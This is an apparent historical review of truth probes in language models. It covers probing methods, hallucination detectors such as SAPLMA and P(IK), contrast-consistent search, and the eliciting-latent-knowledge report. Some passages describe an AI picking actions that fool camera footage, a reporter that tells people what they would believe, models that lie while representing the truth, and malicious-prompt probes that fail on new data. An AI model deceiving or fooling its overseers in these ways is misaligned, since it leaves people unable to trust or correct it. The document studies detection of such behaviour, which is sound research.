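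This supports giving credit for posing the problem, though not necessarily to ELK, because hallucination also gave researchers a reason to look for truth probes. It counts somewhat against the view that truth probes appeared simply because models had become good enough. However, the period was short, and failed attempts on weaker models may have gone unpublished.

### Inheriting a method without citing it

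Neither Burns and colleagues nor Azaria and Mitchell cite Alain and Bengio's work on probing or Belinkov's. Li and colleagues, who introduced inference-time intervention (ITI), cite both. Taken at face value, these citations would mean that ITI grew out of the probing literature and that the other two methods were invented independently.

Burns's essay shows that he knew linear probes as a routine technique, though he did not cite the early papers on them in his work on CCS. He seems to have learned about them at least partly through image recognition, so language research deserves only part of the credit.

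Azaria and Mitchell gave no comparable account of how they came to the method. They tested their classifier on a topic it had not been trained on, which resembles the precautions of Conneau and colleagues. Such tests are good practice throughout machine learning, so the resemblance does not show that they borrowed the idea. They could have learned to train classifiers on a network's activations from the probing literature, from a colleague or from general experience. The method had been invented independently many times by 2016, so they could also have thought of it themselves.

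Even specialists sometimes misattribute ideas in this field. Zhu and colleagues credit control tasks to Hewitt and Manning, but Hewitt and Liang introduced them.

Fitting a linear classifier takes a few lines of code, and one can learn it without reading any paper on probing. Control tasks and untrained baselines are harder to pick up that way, so a researcher who learns probing as common knowledge can easily get the classifier without these checks. The checks have not disappeared from the literature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, teaches selectivity, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang.

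### What skipping the checks can cost

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes that developers had proposed for detecting malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate when trained on one malicious and one harmless dataset and tested on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. The paper cites SAPLMA as an example of probing for truthfulness, but does not cite Alain and Bengio, Belinkov, or Hewitt and Liang.

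They then trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the words and short phrases in the prompts, with no access to a language model's activations. These scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Conneau and colleagues had included almost the same baseline in 2018. Running it on malicious prompts would have shown that the datasets were easy to tell apart by wording, and that a probe's high score was weak evidence that it detected harm.

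The probes performed far worse on new datasets. The accuracy of one trained on Llama-3.1-70B's activations fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so it classified nearly all of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful content of prompts while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the researchers rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%.

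Selectivity would probably not have caught this. Random labels are unrelated to both wording and harm, so a probe that sorted prompts by their phrasing could still be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property itself. Selectivity helps rule out memorisation, but ruling out shortcuts takes other checks, such as word-count baselines and test data that separates the property from its usual wording.

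Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they trained all their probes on datasets in which the harmful requests were phrased similarly. The language models classified at least 96% of the harmful prompts correctly when asked directly, so they had the relevant information. Adding harmless prompts with the same phrasing to the training data might have forced the probes to use that information.

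## Hallucination detectors that read internal states

Hallucination researchers were already examining models' internal states by the end of 2022. Their first detectors based on these states came from machine translation, where a hallucination is a translation that has little or nothing to do with the original sentence. A detector can catch such a translation by checking whether the model used the original sentence, so these first detectors did not test for truth.

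### Translations that ignore the original

In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), Dale, Voita and colleagues gave the example of a system that receives a sentence about a marvellous view from a window and returns "The staff were very friendly and helpful". They reasoned that the source sentence must have little influence on such an output, and that they could measure this influence inside the model.

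Their measure treats each layer's output as a sum of contributions, one from each token. For every word of the translation, they calculated the percentage of the total contribution that came from the original sentence. They then averaged these percentages over the translation and took a low average as a sign of hallucination. The method has no classifier to train, so it needs human labels only for testing.

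The test used 3,415 German-to-English translations, of which annotators had judged 323 to be hallucinations. Dale and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation of another kind. Random guessing scores 0.5. For translations with no support in the original, their measure scored 0.987, compared with 0.935 for the probability the model assigned to its own output. With each threshold set to catch 90% of these translations, 67% of the translations their measure flagged were of this kind, compared with 31% for probability.

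The two measures scored nearly the same on hallucinations of all kinds (0.849 and 0.830). Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over every word favours detecting translations invented from beginning to end. A separate model that compares the meanings of the source sentence and its translation scored higher on the full set, at 0.917.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues took a similar approach a month later in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023). They altered source sentences to provoke hallucinations, compared how much each token contributed to the hallucinated and the normal outputs, and built a lightweight detector from the differences. The detector outperformed classifiers based on large pretrained models on human-labeled English–Chinese and German–English translations.

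Elena Voita, who co-wrote the first paper, had earlier developed the description-length measure for probes with Titov. So at least one specialist in probing was working on hallucination in December 2022, the month CCS came out. Her team did not use a probe and had little need for one, because in translation there is always a source text to compare with the output. A chatbot that answers a question from memory has no such text, and it is only useful to look for a sign of truth in the activations in that case.

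### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, came closer to a truth probe in July 2022, five months before CCS. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they tried two ways of getting a model to assess itself. In the first, they had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and read off the probability it gave to "True". This uses only the model's output. In the second, they trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before any answer exists:

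1. Ask the model the same trivia question 30 times, with some randomness in how it picks each word.
2. Mark every answer right or wrong. If 20 are right, the question enters the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".
3. Add a new output to the model that gives a probability at the last token of the question.
4. Train the new output together with the entire model.

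By the usual definition, P(IK) is not a probe, because a probe leaves the model unchanged and Kadavath and colleagues adjusted all the model's weights. Some of P(IK)'s ability to predict whether the model knows an answer may have come from that training. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) still lists the Kadavath paper among works that train probing classifiers.

The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, predicted its success on new trivia questions well. How well this carried over to other tasks varied a great deal, as the AUROC scores show:

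| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A high P(IK) could mean that this model knows the answer, or just that the question is easy for anybody. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design, trained on different text, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. On the 650 questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A averaged 0.408 and B 0.477. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but only by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. Most of what P(IK) measured on these questions seems to have been common to both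 models.

The prediction also responded to text supplied with the question. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, the model's P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles.

This work is poor evidence that hallucination research reached truth probes on its own. Its long-term motivation was honesty in AI systems, including systems that "have some knowledge or insight that humans lack", the situation ELK addresses. Kadavath and colleagues cite the ELK report and thank Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, for helpful discussions. But they don't present P(IK) as an attempt at ELK, and they mention ELK only to say that research on truthfulness has mostly been about something else, accuracy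 about the world.

*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) later got a similar result with probes. It asked a model each question several times and labelled the question "Known" if every answer was right and "Unknown" if every answer was wrong. Linear probes on the model's internal representations predicted the label accurately. Their accuracy rose quickly from the early to the middle layers, and probes on hidden states stayed accurate up to the output. Questions the model got right only some of the time fit neither label, so these probes had an easier task than P(IK).

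### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell wanted to detect false statements. They argued that a language model has to predict what comes next, which depends on whether the last sentence was true. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer is likely to add that this is an old misconception. After "The Earth orbits the sun", the writer is more likely to move on to other planets. They concluded that a model which predicts well must have some internal representation of whether a sentence is true.

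They also explained that such a model would still write falsehoods because it writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible beginning, because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but hard to finish truthfully. GPT-4 ended the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest of those. A detector running alongside the model could mark the sentence as false, or delete it and have the model try again.

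The Pluto sentence is an error, not a lie, at least if nothing pushed the model to deceive. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* therefore describes a hallucination detector, despite its title.

#### The data and the network

Azaria and Mitchell could not find a dataset of simple statements that were clearly true or false and sorted by topic, so they made one. For five topics, they built the statements from tables of facts. For example, they used hydrogen's row to write the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then made a false version by replacing 1 with 34, from another element's row. For the sixth topic, they had ChatGPT supply well-known scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and Azaria and Mitchell dropped 48 facts that either person questioned. The dataset has 6,084 statements: 1,458 about cities, 1,200 about companies, 1,008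 about animals, 930 about chemical elements, 876 about inventions and 612 scientific facts.

SAPLMA takes the 4,096 numbers in one layer's activation and passes them through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to a single sigmoid output, the probability that the statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell trained it for five passes over five topics, tested it on the sixth, and averaged three runs with different starting weights. They repeated this for five layers in each of two Meta language models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. The table shows the results for each model's best layer, in percent. The last column comes from the same network trained on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model.

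| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 81.3 | 92.2 | 53.6 |
| Inventions | 72.7 | 89.4 | 55.4 |
| Chemical elements | 62.0 | 69.4 | 56.5 |
| Animals | 60.6 | 77.7 | 52.3 |
| Companies | 81.2 | 86.6 | 55.3 |
| Scientific facts | 68.2 | 82.5 | 53.0 |
| Average | 71.0 | 83.0 | 54.3 |

Half the statements are true, so guessing scores about 50%. The BERT column partly serves the same purpose as the word-count baselines in language research. Like word counts, BERT embeddings carry information about wording, so if true statements had been phrased in a telltale way across all six topics, the network could have learned this from BERT too. BERT is an imperfect substitute for an untrained copy of OPT, because the two models differ in many other ways.

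The averages of 71% and 83% are slightly inflated, because each comes from the layer, out of five, that scored highest on the test topics. OPT's middle layer scored 65%. The differences between topics are larger than those between layers. Azaria and Mitchell attribute them to the models' training text, which they suppose covers cities and companies more than elements and animals, though they could not check what it contained.

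Azaria and Mitchell also tested whether OPT-6.7b's output could be used to tell true statements from false ones. With three or five labelled examples in the prompt, OPT classified statements correctly about 54% of the time. Comparing the probabilities of "It is true that X" and "It is false that X" gave 56% accuracy. The raw probability of a sentence could not replace SAPLMA, because it depends on how common the words are. In one example, OPT gave the false "Vaduz is a city in Belgium" a higher probability than the true "Triesenberg is a city in Liechtenstein".

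#### The check with random labels

Azaria and Mitchell tested whether their classifier was memorising its training data. The classifier for OPT's layer 20 was 86.4% accurate on the sentences it had trained on, but only 62.5% accurate when they retrained it with the true/false labels shuffled. They inferred that the network cannot completely memorise its training data, and so must use a real pattern.

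This is doubtful, because the network has about 1.1 million weights and there are about 5,000 training sentences. It could probably memorise them all, but not in five passes. The gap between the two figures still shows that the real labels were easier to fit than random ones. But these scores were measured on the training data, and selectivity compares scores on new data.

#### Statements the model wrote itself

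SAPLMA is meant to judge statements that a model writes. To test this, Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT-6.7b true statements, had it write a statement to follow each one, and discarded any that weren't factual claims. Three people checked the remaining 245 statements on the web and labelled 48.6% of them true. SAPLMA, now trained on all six topics, classified 56% to 64% of them correctly, depending on the layer.

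Part of the trouble was the threshold. SAPLMA classified about 70% of the statements as true, which may mean that it accepted anything plausible. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the statements to find a better threshold. For layer 28, the best layer, they raised it from 0.5 to about 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining statements rose to 71%. Layer 20, the best on the original topics, reached only 66%, which the researchers could not explain. GPT-4, a stronger model that saw only the text, was 84% accurate on the same 245 statements, better than the classifier that read the activations of the model that wrote them.

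Some of the 245 labels are debatable. The judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. The sentences from tables had no such ambiguity, which may have made them easier to classify.

### Whether SAPLMA depended on CCS

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) posted the first version of their paper on 26 April under the title *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*. That version does not mention CCS, but it already has the six topics, the network design, the tests on held-out topics and the 245 statements, and it gives the same accuracies for OPT-6.7b as the published paper. They later added LLaMA2-7b, the "It is true that" comparison, the random-label check and the paragraph in which they reject CCS. They may have known of CCS in April, but they cited it only after the method was complete.

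Azaria and Mitchell's citations also point to research on hallucination. Both versions of their paper begin the discussion of earlier work with hallucination in translation and describe Dale and colleagues' method at length. They then cover errors in summaries, methods that query a model repeatedly, and fine-tuning. Neither version cites the ELK report or Kadavath and colleagues. Dale and colleagues' paper appeared in the same month as CCS, so Azaria and Mitchell were following recent work on hallucination.

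The date of the scientific facts in the dataset counts slightly against independence, because they came from the 13 February version of ChatGPT and so are at least two months younger than CCS. No draft or code from before December 2022 has come to light that would settle the matter, and the authors could have heard of CCS without reading the paper. The published version still claims that the work is "unique" in using hidden activations to judge whether generated statements are true, a page after its paragraph on CCS, so the same claim in the first version doesn't show that the authors were unaware of CCS when they wrote it.

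Azaria and Mitchell report that CCS improves accuracy by about 4 points over asking the model directly, while SAPLMA improves it by nearly 20. This comparison is weak because the two figures come from different models and different questions. OPT-6.7b never got above 52% when they asked it without examples, which left SAPLMA a lot of room for improvement.

On balance, SAPLMA seems to have been invented independently. If so, researchers had enough reason to train a truth probe because of hallucination alone, and without ELK the basic idea would have appeared at most about four months later.

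### Where in an answer to look

SAPLMA reads the activation at the end of a short statement, but real answers are longer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the relevant claim ends at "Hartford", and the activation at the last word may have more to do with what the model wrote after that. Orgad and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the exact answer tokens, which are those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct.

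"LLMs Know More Than They Show" trains linear probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, using answers from four models, versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, to questions from ten datasets. The AUROC results, reported for two of the models, include a baseline that ignores activations and uses the lowest score the model's output layer gave any exact answer token.

| Detector | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: common sense | Mistral: maths | Llama: trivia | Llama: common sense | Llama: maths |
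| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest output score | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe scored higher in every column when it read the exact answer, with gains ranging from 2 points for Llama on trivia to 18 for Mistral on maths. Such a probe can reach an AUROC of roughly 0.83 to 0.95 on the task it trained on, which is good for a linear classifier.

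Most of this performance disappeared when Orgad and colleagues tested a probe on another dataset. Many probes still scored above 0.5, but little of their performance remained after subtracting what the output scores could achieve without a probe, so the results were weaker evidence for a general signal of truth than they first appeared. The measure of transfer was also generous, because it gave a perfect score to a probe that ranked every answer backwards. Orgad and colleagues reasoned that such a probe had still found a relevant direction, but somebody using the detector would not know to reverse the ranking.

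Probes did carry over between tasks that call for similar skills, from one set of factual questions to another and from one test of common sense to another. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate mechanisms for truthfulness rather than one. Their results fit this, but they could also arise if there were a common signal and each probe, trained on a single dataset, had learned something else that predicted the answers there. Orgad and colleagues themselves suggest training on more diverse data as a possible remedy.

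By this point the lines of research had become hard to tell apart. Belinkov, who wrote the review of probing classifiers, co-wrote Orgad's paper, which takes its method and the term for it from that literature. The paper cites CCS and SAPLMA together as earlier probes. Open Philanthropy partly funded the work through an AI alignment grant. These links don't show that the work needed ELK, but they do mean that later hallucination detectors aren't evidence of what hallucination research would have done on its own.

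### Truth, uncertainty or familiarity

A probe can separate right answers from wrong ones without detecting truth. Models tend to be wrong when they are unsure, and unsure about subjects that rarely appear in their training data. A probe that detected only uncertainty, or how familiar the subject is, could therefore do well on most tests of hallucination.

The probe at the end of the question reads the activation before the model has written any of its answer, so it can't be detecting whether the answer is true. On trivia it still scored 0.76 for Mistral, higher than the probe at the last token of the finished answer. It must be detecting something closer to P(IK), the chance that the model will get such a question right. Slobodkin and colleagues also read the activation at that point in their 2023 study of unanswerable questions. Orgad and colleagues object that a probe there cannot work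 in general, because the same model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

Orgad and colleagues' most persuasive evidence that the probe detects more than uncertainty comes from comparing answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe at the exact answer to choose among them. This made the models more accurate on all three tasks tested. The gain reached 30 to 40 points in some of the cases where the model usually gave a wrong answer, or wavered between a right and a wrong one. A probe that only measured the difficulty of the question would have given all 30 answers the same score. The probe wasn't simply picking the most frequent answer either, since it helped most where the model showed no preference for the correct one.

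They also used the 30 samples to sort trivia questions by how the model behaved, and trained probes to recognise each kind of behaviour. The probes recognised questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. For questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Consistent mistakes are thus much harder to detect from the activations than confusion is. This is a problem for hallucination detectors, because asking the same question repeatedly does not expose consistent mistakes either.

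A few of the statements that Azaria and Mitchell tried by hand give mixed evidence on whether SAPLMA detects familiar phrasing rather than truth. SAPLMA gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 0.99 probability of being true, but only 0.05 when "basketball player" was replaced with the rare word "basketeer", a mistake that a detector of familiar phrases would make. However, it gave "The Earth is flat" a probability of only 0.03, although the sentence must be common in OPT's training text and OPT itself assigned it a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates".

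Testing familiarity properly requires knowing what text a model was trained on. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, in *LUMOS*. They wrote multiple-choice questions about facts in that text and compared them with questions about events after the models' release. They also compared common entities with rare ones that appear exactly once in the training text. The first two columns of the table show how well a linear probe separated correct from incorrect answers. The last two give the SAPLMA score, which predicts correctness from activations.

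| Questions | Linear probe, 7B | Linear probe, 32B | SAPLMA, 7B | SAPLMA, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic text, in training data | 80.2 | 71.3 | 75.7 | 82.6 |
| Web text, in training data | 83.3 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 86.2 |
| News quiz, after training | 60.9 | 50.6 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| Current events, after training | 64.3 | 51.1 | 52.9 | 59.5 |
| Common entities | 82.3 | 72.3 | 90.8 | 93.0 |
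| Entities that appear once | 84.3 | 84.3 | 75.7 | 79.4 |

Both kinds of score fall sharply on events the models could not have read about. The drop may not mean that the probes read familiarity, because a perfect truth probe might do no better. Ye and colleagues kept only the later events that all three sizes of model got wrong in all 11 attempts at answering without options. Given four options, the 32B model then chose correctly about 44% of the time. Many of those correct answers must have been guesses, and no activation can show whether a guess will be right. The filtering makes the drop hard to compare with ordinary use, though Ye and colleagues report that the models were also less accurate on an unfiltered set.

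The rare entities make a better test, because they appeared in the models' training text. SAPLMA's score was about 14 to 15 points lower for these than for common ones, as expected if it partly tracks familiarity. But the models also answered these questions less accurately, so the score may have been tracking correctness. The linear probe did no worse on rare entities in the 7B model and 12 points better in the 32B model, so it wasn't simply tracking how often the subject appears in the training text.

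Ye and colleagues conclude more strongly that models encode rare facts they fail to express. They point to the linear probe's 84% on rare entities in the 7B model, which answered only 54% of those questions correctly. But the probe chooses between two options and the model chooses among four, so guessing would give 50% for the probe and 25% for the model. Ye and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that the values of different metrics are not directly comparable. Orgad and colleagues' test with 30 answers better supports the idea that a model can represent a correct answer and still write a wrong one.

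Asking a larger model whether its own answers are right may not be an adequate substitute for such probes. The 32B model judged its answers to academic questions correctly 83.8% of the time, but 83.0% of those answers were right, so a model that always judged its answers correct would have done about as well. On events after its training, its judgements were only 53% to 55% accurate. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for the balance of right and wrong answers.

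*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) goes further, arguing that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. The distinction matters most for falsehoods that rest on things the model remembers well. When a model falsely links two people who appear often in its training data, it may be recalling plenty of knowledge about them, so a detector that measures recall would miss the error. Some of Orgad and colleagues' results are hard to explain by recall alone, particularly the probe's success at choosing between answers to the same question, but this view would predict their poor results on settled mistakes.

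Which of these signals a detector reads may not matter much to a company that wants to warn users about unreliable answers, as long as the detector works on the questions users ask. The choice matters more for catching lies. When a model lies about something that appeared often in its training data, it may show no sign of uncertainty or unfamiliarity, and a detector that relies on those signals would miss the lie. Kadavath and colleagues raised a related problem in 2022, writing that intentional deception would undo the simple trends they had found in models' honest self-assessments.

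## What the eliciting-latent-knowledge agenda added

Azaria and Mitchell could label their training sentences by looking up the facts. The ELK report is about questions that nobody can label reliably, and it argues that labels from easier questions may not be enough. This gave alignment researchers a reason to want truth probes that need no labels.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

In the report's example of a diamond in a vault, Christiano and colleagues give the AI a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. It might pick actions that swap the diamond for a fake, since the footage would look just as good.

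An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label the easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to see. They then hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases too complicated for people to follow.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

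| Is the diamond safe? | True answer | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy case: nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Easy case: a thief takes it in plain view | no | no | no | no |
| Hard case: a thief takes it and fakes the footage | no | yes | no | yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with correct labels. The reporters agree on both, so they incur the same penalty and the labels cannot determine which one training produces. Mistakes in the labels make training favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990.

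Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy that works even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample was enough for them to reject this one. Their counterexample was that training could produce a human simulator, though they didn't claim that it would. They described their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a situation where it fails. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Real models are messier, but Christiano and colleagues thought a sound strategy should also work in this simple case.

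The argument applies to a supervised truth probe, which is a very small reporter. A probe trained on sentences like "Tokyo is in Japan" could find the model's representation of what is true or its representation of what people believe, because the two match on such sentences. Adding popular misconceptions to the training data would separate truth from popular belief, but not from the beliefs of whoever wrote the labels. The remaining ambiguity hardly matters for a hallucination detector that checks facts people can look up, but it matters a great deal when a model represents facts that its labellers don't know.

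A probe trained without labels has no human answers to copy. But a model trained on human writing probably represents what people believe, and the probe might find that representation. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger quotes Burns's hope that a model has only a few "truth-like" features. If so, researchers would need only a little extra information to pick out the right one.

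### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features in a language model besides truth would have this property, so they searched for a direction in activation space that has it.

1. **Build contrast pairs.** Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One is true and the other false, but the method doesn't use the information about which is which.
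2. **Record the activations** for both texts. The main experiments used the last token and the last layer.
3. **Normalise.** Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
4. **Fit a probe.** The probe *p* = σ(**w**·**x** + *b*) has the same form as a supervised one. It gives each pair two probabilities, *p*⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and *p*⁻ that the "No" text is true.
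5. **Minimise two penalties**, averaged over all the pairs. The consistency loss is [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]², and the confidence loss is min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².
6. **Answer new questions** with the average ½[*p*⁺ + (1 − *p*⁻)]. Above 0.5 means "yes".

Step 3 normalises the activations because the two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Suppose an activation were a single number, to which the word "Yes" adds 10 and being true adds 1. A question whose answer is yes would have activations of 11 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text. A question whose answer is no would have 10 and 1. The averages are 10.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". Subtracting the matching average from each activation leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for the first question, and −0.5 and 0.5 for the second. This removes the effect of the word, so true texts are positive and false ones negative.

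Here are the penalties for some possible pairs of probabilities:

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, 1 − *p*⁻ is 0.8, which differs from *p*⁺ by 0.1, and the square of that difference is 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. The averaged prediction is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the predicted answer is "yes".

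Both penalties are necessary because a probe that always gave 0.5 would have no consistency loss, and one that always gave 0 would have no confidence loss.

The second row has the same total as the first but gives the opposite answer. CCS can sort questions into two groups, but it does not identify which group is "yes". To evaluate CCS, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test set and kept the more accurate one, which uses one bit of information from the labels. They also described a way to identify the "yes" group without labels, using statements joined by "and".

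### How well it worked

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about short passages. They compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot and logistic regression. Calibrated zero-shot uses the model's direct answers to the question, with the threshold set so that half of them are "yes". Logistic regression, which they treated as a ceiling, fits an ordinary labelled probe to the same contrast pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over datasets and prompts. It leaves out the sixth model, T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

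| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beat direct questioning by 4 points on average, but by a little under 2 points when T5 is excluded. The probe trained on labels beat CCS by 12.5 points, so the activations contained much more usable information than CCS found.

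Other results were more encouraging. CCS's accuracy varied about half as much across prompt wordings as the accuracy of the model's own answers did. Probes also transferred between tasks. One trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset, so it had learned more than the quirks of product reviews.

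#### The misleading prefix

The experiment most relevant to ELK tested whether CCS still works when a model's answers are wrong. Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions before each prompt, hoping the model would continue the pattern even if its activations still encoded the correct answer. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

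A footnote in the paper weakens the apparent evidence that the model outputs one answer while representing another. UnifiedQA behaved much the same when the prefix contained correct answers, so Burns and colleagues suggest that the prefix may have reduced accuracy only because it was unlike the model's usual input. If so, the test shows that CCS works despite unusual prompts, which is useful but does not show that it can recover knowledge a model withholds.

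The result also depended on where the activations came from. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. CCS stayed accurate on the encoder's activations, but on the decoder's its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's answers. For T5 and UnifiedQA, middle layers also gave better results than final ones. Later experiments on models trained to give wrong answers found a similar pattern.

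### What connects CCS to ELK

Burns and colleagues cite the ELK report in their related-work section, where they write that both projects aim to elicit knowledge that humans cannot evaluate, but that ELK treats this as a worst-case theoretical problem while they treat it as an empirical one. They thank Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for discussions of the work's longer-term impacts. Their title shares the phrase "latent knowledge" with the report.

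So the CCS researchers knew the ELK report and talked to one of its authors, but they may have done the same work without it. Their introduction explains the problem without mentioning ELK. It says that models imitate human errors, and that training on human ratings can reward false answers that the raters can't recognise as false. They thank Jared Kaplan for suggesting experiments. This fits Burns's own account, in which ELK resembled his problem but was not why he expected the problem could be solved.

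The paper also describes how CCS might become a lie detector. Burns and colleagues imagine an AI trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards players for deceiving each other. Such an AI might learn to lie convincingly while still representing the truth, and a method like CCS could then expose the contradiction between its activations and its words. They had not tested this and write that they knew of no way to evaluate lying or deception by models, but they propose lie detection as a good stress test for future work.

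### How much the training objective contributed

Roger made the first detailed criticism three months later. He tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J on the datasets where a probe trained on labels was at least 90% accurate, and added a comparison with randomly weighted probes, which the original paper lacks.

Random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easy datasets, partly because the evaluation allows researchers to swap the two answers, which turns a 25% accurate probe into a 75% accurate one. But swapping can't help much unless true and false statements lie far apart in many directions. CCS still did clearly better than random probes. Roger also found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as probes trained on each dataset separately, so it was picking up something the datasets shared.

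Roger then looked for more probes like it by running CCS again, requiring the new direction to be at right angles to the first, and repeating this until he had 20. Accuracy fell only slightly from each direction to the next. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. He concluded that there are many truth-like features, and that finding the one corresponding to a model's beliefs might be hard.

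One of the CCS researchers replied in the comments that the 20 probes might all be sorting statements in the same way. For example, if every true statement had the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1), each of the three numbers would separate them perfectly. The three directions are at right angles, but they all split the statements identically. Another of Roger's experiments supports the reply. When he removed the single direction from the average false statement to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and the labelled probes fell to about 50%. Settling the matter would require comparing the 20 probes' answers on individual questions, which neither side reported doing.

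The same researcher disputed Roger's description of CCS as better than random "but not by a huge margin", because going from 75% accuracy to 95% cuts the error rate by a factor of five. The researcher did agree that future work should use random probes as a baseline.

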